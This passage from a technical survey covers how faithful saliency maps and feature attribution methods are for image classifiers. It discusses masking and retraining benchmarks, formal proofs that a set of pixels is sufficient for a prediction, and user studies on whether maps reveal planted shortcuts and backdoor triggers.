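With black patches, Grad-CAM barely beat the random ranking, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. This shows that black patches lower the model's confidence almost regardless of what they cover, so Grad-CAM's score of 0.347 is not as good a result as the similar 0.336 from attention masking.

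Attention masking works only for transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. It excludes the removed patches from this step, so they don't need to be replaced with anything. Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled choice, and it separated the methods from random most clearly. The test is still not entirely natural for a model trained on complete scans. Their model was right on only 57 percent of the test scans, so the ranking of methods may differ for better models.

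### Several sufficient sets

If a search returns only the head from the dog photograph, that explanation is true, but a developer would be wrong to conclude from it that the model ignores the body.

Searches on real images also find different regions depending on their settings. Gu and colleagues ran TRACE on the same images with different mask sizes. On average, the four-region masks contained only 43 percent of the top four regions from the eight-region masks. Some of this variation comes from random sampling, but an image may also contain several sets of regions that work about equally well.

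A simple remedy is to mask the set the search found and search again in what remains. In the dog example, the second search would find the body. Sufficient Input Subsets, an older search method, returns several separate sets for this reason. None of these searches guarantees that the answer would stay the same if the masked regions held different values.

### When a method optimizes its own test

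Greedy search and PhaseWin choose regions using the same outputs that insertion and deletion record, so their high scores partly reflect how well they optimize those outputs. The plain gradient doesn't have this advantage. *PhaseWin* also reports μ-fidelity, which tests random sets of regions instead of following the ranking. On this measure, the search methods lost their large lead and scored slightly below the gradient methods for CLIP ViT-L/14, with 0.174 for greedy search and 0.172 for PhaseWin, against 0.188 for the plain gradient and 0.189 for Integrated Gradients.

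A search can also find "evidence" for an answer that the model did not choose. On images that CLIP had misclassified, a greedy search for regions supporting the true class raised the probability of that class to an average peak of 0.74 when the model was shown only some regions. This helps identify what caused the error, but it also shows that a mask can produce a high probability for a class without explaining the model's decision on the full image.

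In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) built a method that optimizes the insertion curve directly. It uses gradients to adjust a partly transparent mask to maximize the output at each level of masking. The method got the highest insertion scores on every network they tested, but its maps were noisy fragments, and it could produce the target prediction from an all-black input.

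To see whether these scores depended on the model's original computation, Zhang and McMillan looked inside the networks:

1. On the unmasked image, they switched off internal features one by one, always choosing the one that hurt the prediction most, until the class probability had fallen below half its original value.
2. They measured the insertion area again with these features switched off.
3. They divided the new area by the old one.

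A faithful map should lose much of its score in this test, because the features behind the original prediction are gone. The optimized maps kept about 80 percent of their score, so the masked images must have been reaching the same answer largely through other features. To prevent this, Zhang and McMillan block any optimization step that would push an internal value further from its value on the original image. PhaseWin and TRACE probably have less of this problem, because a search over 64 whole regions has far less freedom to exploit a network than a mask that can change every pixel. They can still have it, and the internal test would be a good way to check.

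### Retraining, infilling and trend-based tests

One way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to train a model on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) does this with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how far accuracy falls. A large fall means that the removed pixels carried information that the new model could not replace.

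Retraining takes a lot of compute because the benchmark trains five models for each combination of attribution method and removal level. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels with three runs each. That required 120 training runs, so the paper had to use CIFAR-10 instead of the much larger ImageNet.

ROAR also measures a series of new models, so, as *GANMEX* (2020) points out, its scores reflect the dataset more than the particular model a developer usually wants to understand. Suppose a map correctly shows that a classifier recognizes horses by a copyright tag. After someone removes the tags and retrains, the new model can learn to recognize the horse itself. Accuracy then barely falls, and the correct map gets a bad score. The ROAR paper notes that when several features carry the same information, accuracy may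 not fall until all of them are removed.

This redundancy can be large in photographs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and found that, for Integrated Gradients and two other methods, accuracy did not fall until 70 percent of the pixels were removed. It also found that smoothing its own maps made them perform as well as Grad-CAM on ROAR. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes this bias toward blurry maps as persistent.

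Another approach, which takes less computation, is to fill the gaps more realistically. ROAD, a test that needs no retraining, estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses both ROAD and a plain average colour, which shows whether a result depends on the filling. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) instead fills the gaps with noise computed separately for each image. Infilling adds little computation to a forward pass, but if the neighbours reveal the missing content, the estimate may restore some of the evidence. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found that ROAD, too, favours blurry maps.

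Another option is to fine-tune a copy of the model on randomly masked images and run the masking tests on the copy. This takes one short training run for all attribution methods, far less training than ROAR needs. But the copy may learn to use evidence that the original ignores, so any bug found in the copy needs checking in the original.

He and colleagues use three trend-based tests instead of masking. Two of them plant a backdoor, a small pattern (such as a white square in a corner) that makes the model output a chosen label.

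- In the evolving-model-with-backdoor test, they save copies of the model while it learns the backdoor. As the probability of the chosen label rises, the map should cover more of the square.
- In the partial-trigger test, the model already has the backdoor, and they add the square to an image bit by bit. Again the map should follow the probability.
- In the evolving-model test, they use no backdoor and save copies during ordinary training. When the model's error changes a lot between two copies, the map should change a lot as well.

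Each test gives a correlation between the two trends, where 1 is perfect agreement. On CIFAR-10, the average over the three tests was 0.62 for Integrated Gradients and 0.71 for both occlusion and a version of Integrated Gradients that averages the squared maps of noisy copies of the image. The tests can disagree sharply. In the paper's examples for one type of network, the plain gradient scored 0.98 in the evolving-model-with-backdoor test and −0.88 in the partial-trigger test.

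Trend-based tests need extra training and five to ten saved copies of the model or versions of the input. They avoid unfamiliar inputs because the model has been trained on images with the square. But a method that finds a white square may miss a subtler shortcut, and the two backdoor tests examine an altered model. The evolving-model test also assumes that when error falls sharply, the model has changed which evidence it uses, but the model may only have become more confident in the same evidence.

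He and colleagues tried their tests on a classifier trained on aeroplanes in front of coasts and cats in bedrooms. It was 97 percent accurate on such images, 90 percent on backgrounds alone and 58 percent on objects alone. The noise-averaging version of Integrated Gradients did better than the ordinary one in the trend-based tests, and its maps matched the background more closely (a similarity of 0.81 compared with 0.25). This agreement supports the tests, though the comparison treats only the background as correct. The classifier was a little better than chance on objects alone, so the ordinary version's marking of the aeroplane as well wasn't entirely wrong. For this bug, the most convincing evidence came from running the model on backgrounds alone, which required no map.

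### When a passed test supports a debugging conclusion

Suppose a map highlights a small tag, and the model still answers "horse" when a developer hides everything else. That supports the claim that the tag is sufficient for this image if

- the model does not answer "horse" for the baseline alone,
- other regions of the same size and shape do clearly worse, and
- the result holds for several baselines.

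With three baselines and 20 control regions, this takes 66 forward passes, including one for each blank image. If the map were uninformative, the tag would beat all 20 controls on a given baseline only about 5 percent of the time. The comparison is unfair if the tag comes from a search that maximized the same output, because the search tried hundreds of regions and kept the best. The developer should then run the search on the controls too, or test the tag on images that the search did not use.

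A good masking score shows only that the map fits the model. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, put pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a coloured square that usually matched the label. They measured a network's reliance on the square directly, by comparing its accuracy on images with only the clothing and on images with only the square. A network trained in the ordinary way did better with only the square, so maps that highlighted the square could be highly faithful.

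Dembinsky and colleagues then trained networks with outlines of the clothing as extra guidance. In one setting, where the square matched the label 95 percent of the time, combining four training objectives made the network more accurate when the squares were random. The network also relied more on the clothing and less on the square, and its maps covered more of the clothing. Yet the masking score fell for all six kinds of map. They suggest that the maps shifted towards the clothing faster than the network's reliance did. A developer choosing between the two networks by masking score would have kept the one that relied more on the square.

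The developer has to test a shortcut on many images to show that it affects more than one, for instance by adding the tag to photographs of cars. If a map highlights an aeroplane and the model can predict the label from the aeroplane alone, the strip of blue padding around it may also be enough. To rule that out, the developer has to hide the aeroplane and run the model on the rest of the image.

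## Proving that a set of features is enough

A masking test tries only one or a few replacements for the hidden parts of an input, and other replacements might change the model's prediction. A proof of sufficiency shows that when a set of features S is fixed, no change to the other features within a chosen distance, called the perturbation radius, can change the predicted class. Running the model on every permitted input is infeasible, because even ten free pixels with five possible brightness values each allow almost ten million images.

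### Checking one set

A neural network verifier is a program that tries either to prove that no allowed input changes the class or to find a counterexample, which is an allowed input that does. Each ReLU unit is in one of two states, either passing its value on or outputting zero. If the verifier knows the state of every unit, the network is a linear formula and the check is easy, but 20 units in unknown states have about a million possible combinations.

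Verifiers therefore start by computing bounds on each unit's value, which settles the state of many units. If the bounds don't decide the question, the verifier picks an unsettled unit, treats its two states as separate cases and computes new bounds for each. This is called branch and bound. Some verifiers stop after the first set of bounds, which is much faster but leaves more questions undecided.

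Bassan and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. One forward pass can confirm a counterexample, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find one or rule one out quickly for every network.

### The greedy search

To find a minimal sufficient set, a program can ask the verifier one question per feature:

1. Start with S containing every feature, which is always sufficient.
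2. Pick a feature and ask whether S is still sufficient without it.
3. If the verifier proves that it is, drop the feature. Otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

If the verifier returns a correct answer to every query, the final set S is minimal. Each feature left in S was needed when it was tested, and S has only shrunk since then, so the feature is still needed.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate the search with a network that has three inputs, three hidden ReLU units (h₁, h₂ and h₃) and two classes. For the input (0, 1, 1), class 1 scores 15 and class 2 scores 46. Suppose that free inputs can take any value from 0 to 1. To test whether features 2 and 3 are enough, we hold both at 1, let feature 1 vary and work out the range of each unit:

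- h₁ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ lies between 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.
- h₂ also lies between 3 and 5, and h₃ between 6 and 7.
- Class 1 scores 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃, which lies between 6 + 3 + 6 = 15 and 10 + 5 + 7 = 22.
- Class 2 scores h₁ + h₂ + 5h₃ + 10, which lies between 3 + 3 + 30 + 10 = 46 and 5 + 5 + 35 + 10 = 55.

Class 2 scores at least 46 and class 1 at most 22, so no value of feature 1 can change the class. The search drops feature 1 and tries feature 2. With only feature 3 fixed, class 2 still scores at least 37 and class 1 at most 22, so the search drops feature 2 as well. With all three features free, the score ranges are [10, 55] for class 2 and [0, 22] for class 1. These overlap, so the search keeps feature 3.

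Class 2 always wins despite the overlap, because its score minus class 1's is 10 − h₁ + 4h₃ and h₁ never exceeds 5, so the empty set is sufficient. Interval arithmetic can't show this because it bounds the two scores separately, as if one could be at its lowest while the other is at its highest. A set that appears minimal under a rough verifier may therefore contain features that could be dropped under a more exact one.

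The order in which the search tries to drop features also matters. In the OR model, where either a horse or a copyright tag is enough for the answer "horse", the search drops whichever it tries first and returns the other. Bassan and colleagues start with the pixels that influence the output least. For handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, which have 784 pixels each, this gave sets of 153 pixels on average, compared with 176 when the pixels were ordered by SHAP scores and 231 when they were in their normal order. Attribution scores can therefore help with a proof even if nobody trusts them as an explanation, because a set found with a bad order is larger but still enough for the answer.

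### Merging neurons to save time

Each question is easier to answer for a smaller network. Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave similarly and replace them with a range wide enough to cover all of them. The smaller network then outputs a range for each class that always contains the original network's score, so any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

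In the toy network with features 2 and 3 fixed, merging all three hidden units gives them a shared range of 3 to 7. Class 1 then scores between 12 and 28, and class 2 between 31 and 59. These ranges are wider than before but still don't overlap.

| Fixed features | Merged units | Class 1 | Class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | None | [15, 22] | [46, 55] | Proved |
| 2 and 3 | All three | [12, 28] | [31, 59] | Proved |
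| 3 | All three | [4, 28] | [17, 59] | Undecided |
| 3 | h₁ and h₂ | [8, 22] | [37, 55] | Proved |

When the check on the small network is inconclusive, the program looks for a counterexample and runs the original network on it. If the class changes, the feature has to stay. Otherwise the program restores some of the merged neurons and repeats the check. It starts with 10 percent of the neurons and adds 10 percentage points at a time, up to the full network.

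This produces the same set of features as the ordinary greedy search, but takes 41 percent less time on MNIST, 36 percent less on CIFAR-10 and 56 percent less on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. A developer can also stop early and still have a provably sufficient set, though it may be larger than necessary.

### Minimal sets and smallest sets

No feature can be removed from a minimal set, but a different sufficient set may be smaller. For example, a neural additive model computes each feature's contribution with a separate small network and adds up the results. Suppose the score can fall by 5 before the class changes, and freeing four features can lower it by at most 4, 2, 2 and 1, respectively. If the search frees the first feature, it can then free only the fourth, so two features remain fixed. If it frees the last three instead, only one remains fixed.

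*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) uses this structure to find the smallest set. The method bounds the largest possible drop for each feature, sorts the features by it, and uses binary search to find how many it can free. After sorting, the number of verifier queries grows logarithmically with the number of features.

For general networks the task is far harder. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that it is just as hard even when each contribution can depend on only a small, fixed number of features together. Unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false, no polynomial number of verifier queries is enough in the worst case. To get around this, they use a stricter test in which a feature shared by two contributions may take a different value in each. Any set that passes is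 also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may not be the smallest such set.

### Anchors and Sufficient Input Subsets

Two older methods look for sufficient sets without a verifier. Anchors searches for a set that keeps the predicted class the same with high probability when the other features vary at random. Sufficient Input Subsets masks features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowers the score least, and then restores them in reverse order until the score passes a threshold.

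Bassan and colleagues compared both with their own method on 100 images per dataset. The table shows the share of sets that were provably sufficient and the average time per image.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25%, 0.6 s | 3%, 1.2 s | 17%, 0.1 s |
| Sufficient Input Subsets | 22%, 323 s | 0%, 554 s | 6%, 95 s |
| Greedy proof, full network | 100%, 208 s | 100%, 1,838 s | 100%, 23,504 s |
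| Greedy proof with merging | 100%, 122 s | 100%, 1,181 s | 100%, 10,235 s |

On MNIST, Sufficient Input Subsets took longer than even a proof on the full network, and most of its sets still failed the sufficiency check. On the traffic signs, a proof with merging took almost three hours per image.

The comparison judges the two older methods by a standard they were not designed to meet. Anchors can replace whole regions of an image, a far larger change than the radius of 0.01 used in the proofs on MNIST and GTSRB, but it considers only random replacements. The proofs cover even the worst possible change, but only within that radius. Passing either test therefore does not guarantee passing the other.

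*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) reports very different figures for the same two methods. The researchers held each set of pixels fixed and ran an adversarial attack, a gradient-guided search for a counterexample, on the remaining pixels. On MNIST, the attack found no counterexample for 97.5 percent of the sets from Anchors and 98.1 percent of those from Sufficient Input Subsets, even though the radius was 0.12. When the researchers set all the other pixels to black instead, only 16 and 46 percent of the sets, respectively, kept the class.

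The two papers used different networks and different checks. An attack can miss a counterexample and make an insufficient set look sufficient, while a verifier that relies on rough bounds may fail to confirm a sufficient set. The 25 percent figure for Anchors on MNIST is therefore hard to generalize to another network.

The traffic-sign images also come with outlines of the signs. Of the pixels in the proved sets, 93 percent lay within the outlines, compared with 60 percent for Anchors. This makes the proved sets more plausible, but if the network had relied on the background, the proved sets would have fallen outside the sign and been just as sufficient.

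### Small changes, large sets and small networks

For CIFAR-10, Bassan and colleagues used a radius of only 0.001 because the network was not very robust. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, and ordinary image files store them in steps of about 0.004. On that scale, a change of 0.001 is too small for such a file to store, so the guarantee covers only values that would never occur in practice.

A larger radius gives a stronger guarantee but also a larger set. On MNIST, raising the radius from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average set from 59 to 219 pixels and the computing time from 53 to 110 seconds. At 219 pixels, the set covers more than a quarter of the image, so a developer may learn little from it.

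De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) tested larger networks and larger changes to the input in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*. Their largest network has about 230,000 ReLU units, and its original developers had trained it so that verifiers could prove its answers stable. With a radius of about 0.06, an ordinary greedy search on a CIFAR-10 photograph took seven hours and kept 731 of the 1,024 pixels, because the verifier ran out of time on each of them without finding a counterexample.

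To fix this, they label such pixels "unknown" and let them vary in later queries. This allows more changes at once, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The search then took 1.8 hours and kept 733 pixels, of which 467 had a counterexample and 266 were unknown. Fixing all 733 still guarantees the class, but the 467 are more informative. These figures are averages over only three images.

Freeing many pixels at once would save time, but checking each pixel separately doesn't prove that they can all be freed together. In the OR model, either the horse or the tag can be freed, but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) handles this by computing a linear bound on how much rival classes could gain on the predicted class, which gives each pixel a worst-case contribution. It frees as many pixels as possible while keeping their total contribution within the predicted class's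 lead, then recomputes the bounds and repeats.

On a small traffic-sign network, this took 7.4 seconds per image, compared with 185 seconds for the best earlier method, and the sets were slightly smaller (322 pixels against 338). On a small residual network for CIFAR-10, where exact methods ran out of time or memory, it took about 32 minutes per image and kept more than half of the pixels. The sets from FAME are sufficient, but because the bounds are rough, they may include pixels that a better verifier would leave out.

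Verifiers are improving, and researchers now test them on networks that developers use in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists test problems for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months, mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8.

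However, each competition problem is a single query, while a greedy search needs one query per pixel. The 18 problems for VGG-16 had an average time limit of 20 minutes. If every query took that long, a greedy search on one 224-by-224-pixel photograph would take almost two years. The competition's vision transformers are much smaller, with two or three layers, and reach only about 60 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

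### Weaker guarantees that cost less

A developer who can accept a small chance of failure does not need a verifier. A set of features is probabilistically sufficient if the class stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ when the other features are drawn at random from a chosen distribution. Suppose the developer holds the set fixed, draws the other features 300 times and sees no change of class. If the true failure rate were 1 percent or more, this would happen at most about 5 percent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

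This check takes 300 forward passes for a network of any size, as long as the random draws were not used to choose the set. The result depends on the distribution the draws come from. Random noise will almost never contain a copyright tag, so the check would not reveal that adding one changes the answer to "horse".

A related guarantee is that an attribution is stable. Suppose the model predicts the right class when it sees only the highest-scoring features. The attribution is stable if revealing a limited number of other features can't change that prediction. One way to guarantee this is smoothing, which Bassan and colleagues list among the ways to reduce the computation that formal explanations need. Smoothing averages the model's output over many copies of the input with random features hidden, which limits how much any one feature can affect the average. The guarantee applies to the smoothed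 model, so a developer would have to deploy that model or accept that the original may behave differently.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* trains the network itself to name a sufficient set. The network has two outputs, the prediction and a score for each feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the set S. During training, each input goes through the network a second time with the features outside S replaced. The training then minimizes the sum of three penalties:

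- the ordinary prediction error,
- a penalty if the second pass does not give the same class as the first,
- a penalty for high feature scores, which keeps S small.

To test whether a set of features is sufficient, a developer can replace the other features with a fixed baseline, random values or the result of an adversarial attack, depending on the kind of sufficiency they want. The networks trained with attacks produced their sets almost instantly, while Anchors needed about two minutes per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

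| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the network's own sets | 1.4% of the image | 13.0% | 0.5% |
| Own sets that survived an attack | 99.3% | 90.4% | 80.9% |
| Anchors sets that survived an attack | 97.5% | 86.5% | 88.9% |
| Change in accuracy from the training | +0.15% | −1.96% | −4.7% |

On ImageNet, the network's sets were less reliable than those from Anchors but far smaller (Anchors kept about 20 percent of the image). With either method, surviving an attack does not prove that a set is sufficient. Because the network both chooses the pixels and classifies from them, it could learn to encode the class in *which* pixels it keeps. The set would then be sufficient without being the evidence behind the first prediction. Someone debugging an existing model would also be examining a new network with different weights.

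Reusing work may also make full proofs faster, since successive queries in a greedy search differ by only a few features. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has ruled out. These combinations stay impossible if the next query allows fewer changes, but a greedy search allows more changes each time it frees a feature, which may make some of them possible.

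The method made a different verification task 1.9 times faster but helped little in proving that a set of features is enough. Only 70 of 1,000 traffic-sign images could benefit, and for those the average set shrank from 848.5 features to 844.2 within the same time limit. De Palma and colleagues reuse only how the verifier divided the previous problem into cases, which remains valid whether the next query allows more or fewer changes. This reuse, a faster search for counterexamples and better grouping of the queries together made proofs up to 16 times faster on a network with 100 ReLU units.

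## Which bugs saliency maps reveal and which they miss

A faithful map can still miss a bug, because some bugs hardly change which parts of the input a model relies on. To learn which bugs maps reveal, researchers deliberately add one to a model and check whether it shows up in the maps.

### A spurious background

Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2020 with four bugs. The first was the spurious background described earlier, where a classifier told birds from dogs by the sky or bamboo forest behind them. The researchers made maps with 15 attribution methods and compared them with two reference masks:

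- The ideal mask gives the whole background full importance and the animal none.
- The relaxed mask multiplies the ideal mask by the map that the same method produces for the background alone, with no animal in the picture.

The scores come from the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two pictures look. Identical pictures score 1, and a map of random noise scored almost exactly 0. Against the relaxed mask, the 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, with the plain gradient at 0.83. Against the ideal mask, 13 of them scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored less than 0.1. VarGrad, one of those two, scored highest on the relaxed mask. Its maps are probably dark except for a few bright pixels, so they resemble each other but look nothing like a uniformly bright background.

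The relaxed scores are weaker evidence than they seem. A map that traced the outlines in the photograph, regardless of the model, would probably score well too, since the bamboo has the same outlines with or without a dog in front of it. Guided Backpropagation, which still draws outlines after much of a network has been randomized, scored 0.82. The study doesn't report a score for maps from a classifier that doesn't use backgrounds, which would have been a useful control.

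In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) also dispute the ideal mask. They trained a model on the same dataset and found that it could classify the animals alone as well as the backgrounds alone. A faithful map of such a model might mark the animal too.

### A tag, stripes and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether saliency maps would alert a developer who does not know what the shortcut is. In one task, a model sorted radiographs of children's hands into five stages of development. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training images of the pre-puberty class.

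They first checked that each model used its signal. They took signal-free images that the model had assigned to classes other than pre-puberty, added the signal, and counted how many the model then classified as pre-puberty. If more than 85 percent switched, they counted the model as reliant on the signal. A normal model had to stay below 10 percent for all three signals. This check requires two forward passes per image and no saliency maps, but a developer can run it only for a signal they already suspect.

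The researchers then compared maps, again by structural similarity. These are the results for the hospital tag in the hand radiographs:

| Measure | Maps | Compared with | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Reliant model, images with the tag | A mask of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | Reliant model, images without the tag | Normal model, images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.75 |
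| False alarm | Normal model, images with the tag | Reliant model, images with the tag | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against the true mask | Normal model, images with the tag | A mask of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.61 |

When the model relied on the tag and the tag was in the image, the gradient maps marked it, with a similarity to the mask of 0.65. But maps of a model that ignored the tag were almost as similar (0.56), and among dog-breed classifiers, maps of the model that ignored the tag were more similar (0.76 against 0.71). As with the watermarks on cats and dogs, a bright tag in a map is weak evidence that the model uses it. Part of the similarity may arise because the mask is black almost everywhere and so resembles any mostly dark map.

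The blur was harder to find than the tag. In the hand radiographs, the gradient's known-signal score fell from 0.65 for the tag to 0.21 for the blur, and no method scored above 0.35 for the blur on any of the three tasks. The size of the gradient's drop is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the gradient 0.70 for what appears to be the same comparison. Some drop would make sense, since a blur removes detail over a large area and there is no object for a map to highlight. Someone who sees a faint glow over the background also has no reason to think of blur.

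### If the tag is not in the picture

A developer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. The cause-for-concern measure simulates this situation. A high score is bad because it means that the maps for a model that relies on the tag look like those for a normal model. Adebayo and colleagues interpret their scores as evidence that the maps don't reveal this reliance.

The scores don't support this conclusion very well. On the hand radiographs, the gradient scored 0.37, SmoothGrad 0.39 and Integrated Gradients 0.35. By the paper's own rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so the two models' maps did look different. Only Guided Backpropagation, at 0.75, clearly fits the conclusion.

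But low scores don't show that the maps would help, either. Maps from two normal models trained with different random seeds may differ just as much, in which case the difference has nothing to do with the tag. The researchers trained five models of each kind with different seeds, so they could have measured this, but they report no comparisons between normal models. A developer also usually has only one model, with no normal model to compare it with. The conclusion is still plausible, since a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't there, but it needs better support than this measure provides.

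### Features that the model has to use

Zhou and colleagues planted features in a way that left the model no alternative. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and, for each pair of species, kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. A model that uses only the birds then has an expected accuracy of at most

- max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5, the birds carry no information about the label. The researchers next altered every image with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its hue. Any model that scores well above 50 percent on a large test set must be using the alteration.

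Of 100 such models, 70 reached more than 95 percent accuracy. For these, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the altered region, but none of the five attribution methods consistently placed it there. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 percent of its attribution inside regions that covered 40 percent of the image. A random map would have put 40 percent there.

Most methods did not improve as the alterations became more visible, or as the model learned to rely on them during training. SHAP improved in both cases, but only for watermarks. Maps also marked the watermark's location more often when the watermark was present than when its absence was the reason for the answer. If every positive image has a watermark, an empty corner is good evidence for a negative label, but it is hard to produce a map that highlights an empty corner, and even harder to interpret one.

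The method gave similar results for text. Zhou and colleagues assigned random labels to beer reviews and changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The classifier was more than 97 percent accurate, so it must have been relying on the articles. Articles made up 7.9 percent of the words, but over 11 training runs they got on average only 10.3 percent of the attention weight. Someone looking at the weights would not have noticed anything odd about "the".

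Models that must select some words and classify from those alone did much better. Most of them selected almost exactly the articles. But when the researchers added other articles unrelated to the label, the models sometimes selected those too. Jasmijn Bastings and others also planted shortcuts in text in 2021. According to Adebayo and colleagues' summary, they found that the best attribution method depends on the task, the kind of shortcut and the dataset.

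Picking a method because it found a shortcut in someone else's model is therefore risky. Zhou and colleagues recommend first training a model that is certain to use a known feature and checking that the planned method highlights it. The one extra training run seems well worth it for a team that will look at thousands of maps, provided the known feature resembles the shortcuts the team is worried about.

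### Wrong labels, reset weights and unfamiliar inputs

The other three bugs in the 2020 study were harder to see in maps, or easier to find without them. To test for wrong labels, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the labels in the training set of birds and dogs. They compared maps of the same training image from two models, one trained with the correct label for that image and one with the wrong label. The maps had a similarity between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method.

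This is expected, because a dog labeled "bird" still looks like a dog, and either model may rely on the dog's head. The map shows where the evidence is but not whether the label was right.

Influence functions seem better suited to finding mislabeled training examples. They estimate how much the model's error on an example would change if a given training example had more weight. A mislabeled example tends to have a large influence on itself, since little else in the data supports its label. In a small trial with 50 examples, ranking the training set this way meant checking 11 percent of it on average. The researchers call this promising but say it needs much more testing.

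To study reset weights, they repeated the randomization test on VGG-16. Guided Backpropagation failed again, as did several related methods, including one version of LRP. Resetting a classifier's top layer ruins its predictions, so an accuracy test on a few hundred labeled images would reveal the bug sooner than even a map from a method that passes.

A quick look at a saliency map can mislead when the input is unfamiliar to the model. The researchers gave pictures of clothing to a model trained on clothing and to models trained on digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. The gradient maps from the wrong models had a similarity of 0.57 to 0.70 to those from the right one, because a shirt's outline appears in all of them. But the correlation between the pixel rankings was almost zero. A developer who saw the outline might think that a digit classifier was using the shirt's features sensibly.

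### What people conclude from the maps

Even when a saliency map contains the right information, a person still has to draw the right conclusion from it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption printed at the bottom. In one dataset the caption always matched the picture, and in others it was often a random word. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to measure how much each network depended on the caption.

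Fifty online workers then used maps made with Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the model. The maps conveyed the right order of importance 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one method conveyed the right order, the other did not.

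Comparing two regions of a saliency map is hard. A caption's sharp edges tend to look bright, so a viewer has to weigh a small bright strip against a large dim area. The study doesn't show that people would fail to spot a caption as a possible shortcut.

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predictions and maps for each model, then rated from 1 to 5 whether it was ready for sale. They firmly rejected models that had a reset top layer, had been trained on random labels, or were tested on breeds absent from their training data. Participants nearly always cited the wrong predictions as their reason, and rarely the maps.

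The spurious background was different. Each breed had its own background in training, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees, and the test images kept these backgrounds. The predictions were therefore presumably right, which left the maps as the main clue. The average ratings were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
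| Reliant on the background | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, people trusted the faulty model much less than the normal one. With Integrated Gradients, they rated it slightly higher. So for this bug, the maps affected people's judgment, but whether they helped depended on the method. Some participants still recommended the faulty model, although for every method a majority said its maps did not highlight what they expected. Many people can also check dog-breed predictions themselves, and testers who can't might rely on maps more.

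In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues ran a larger study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other group uninformed. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested a ranking of influential training images and TCAV, a method that Kim and colleagues introduced. To use TCAV, a developer collects examples of a concept, such as images with a hospital tag, and finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates them from other images. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction would raise the class score. A control group saw only predictions. These are the median ratings:

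| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Reliant model, not told | Reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who saw only predictions, the warning lowered the median rating of the normal model from 4 to 3 and left that of the reliant model at 4, so it made them suspicious of the wrong model.

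No method led people who did not know about the signal to clearly reject the reliant model, so the paper concludes that none worked for them. SmoothGrad maps did lower this group's median for that model from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference, and an undecided tester might investigate further. Only informed people using TCAV had a median as low as 2, and TCAV needs examples of the signal the developer is looking for. TCAV also failed to detect the blur, even when the researchers tested for it.

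### Summarizing maps over a dataset

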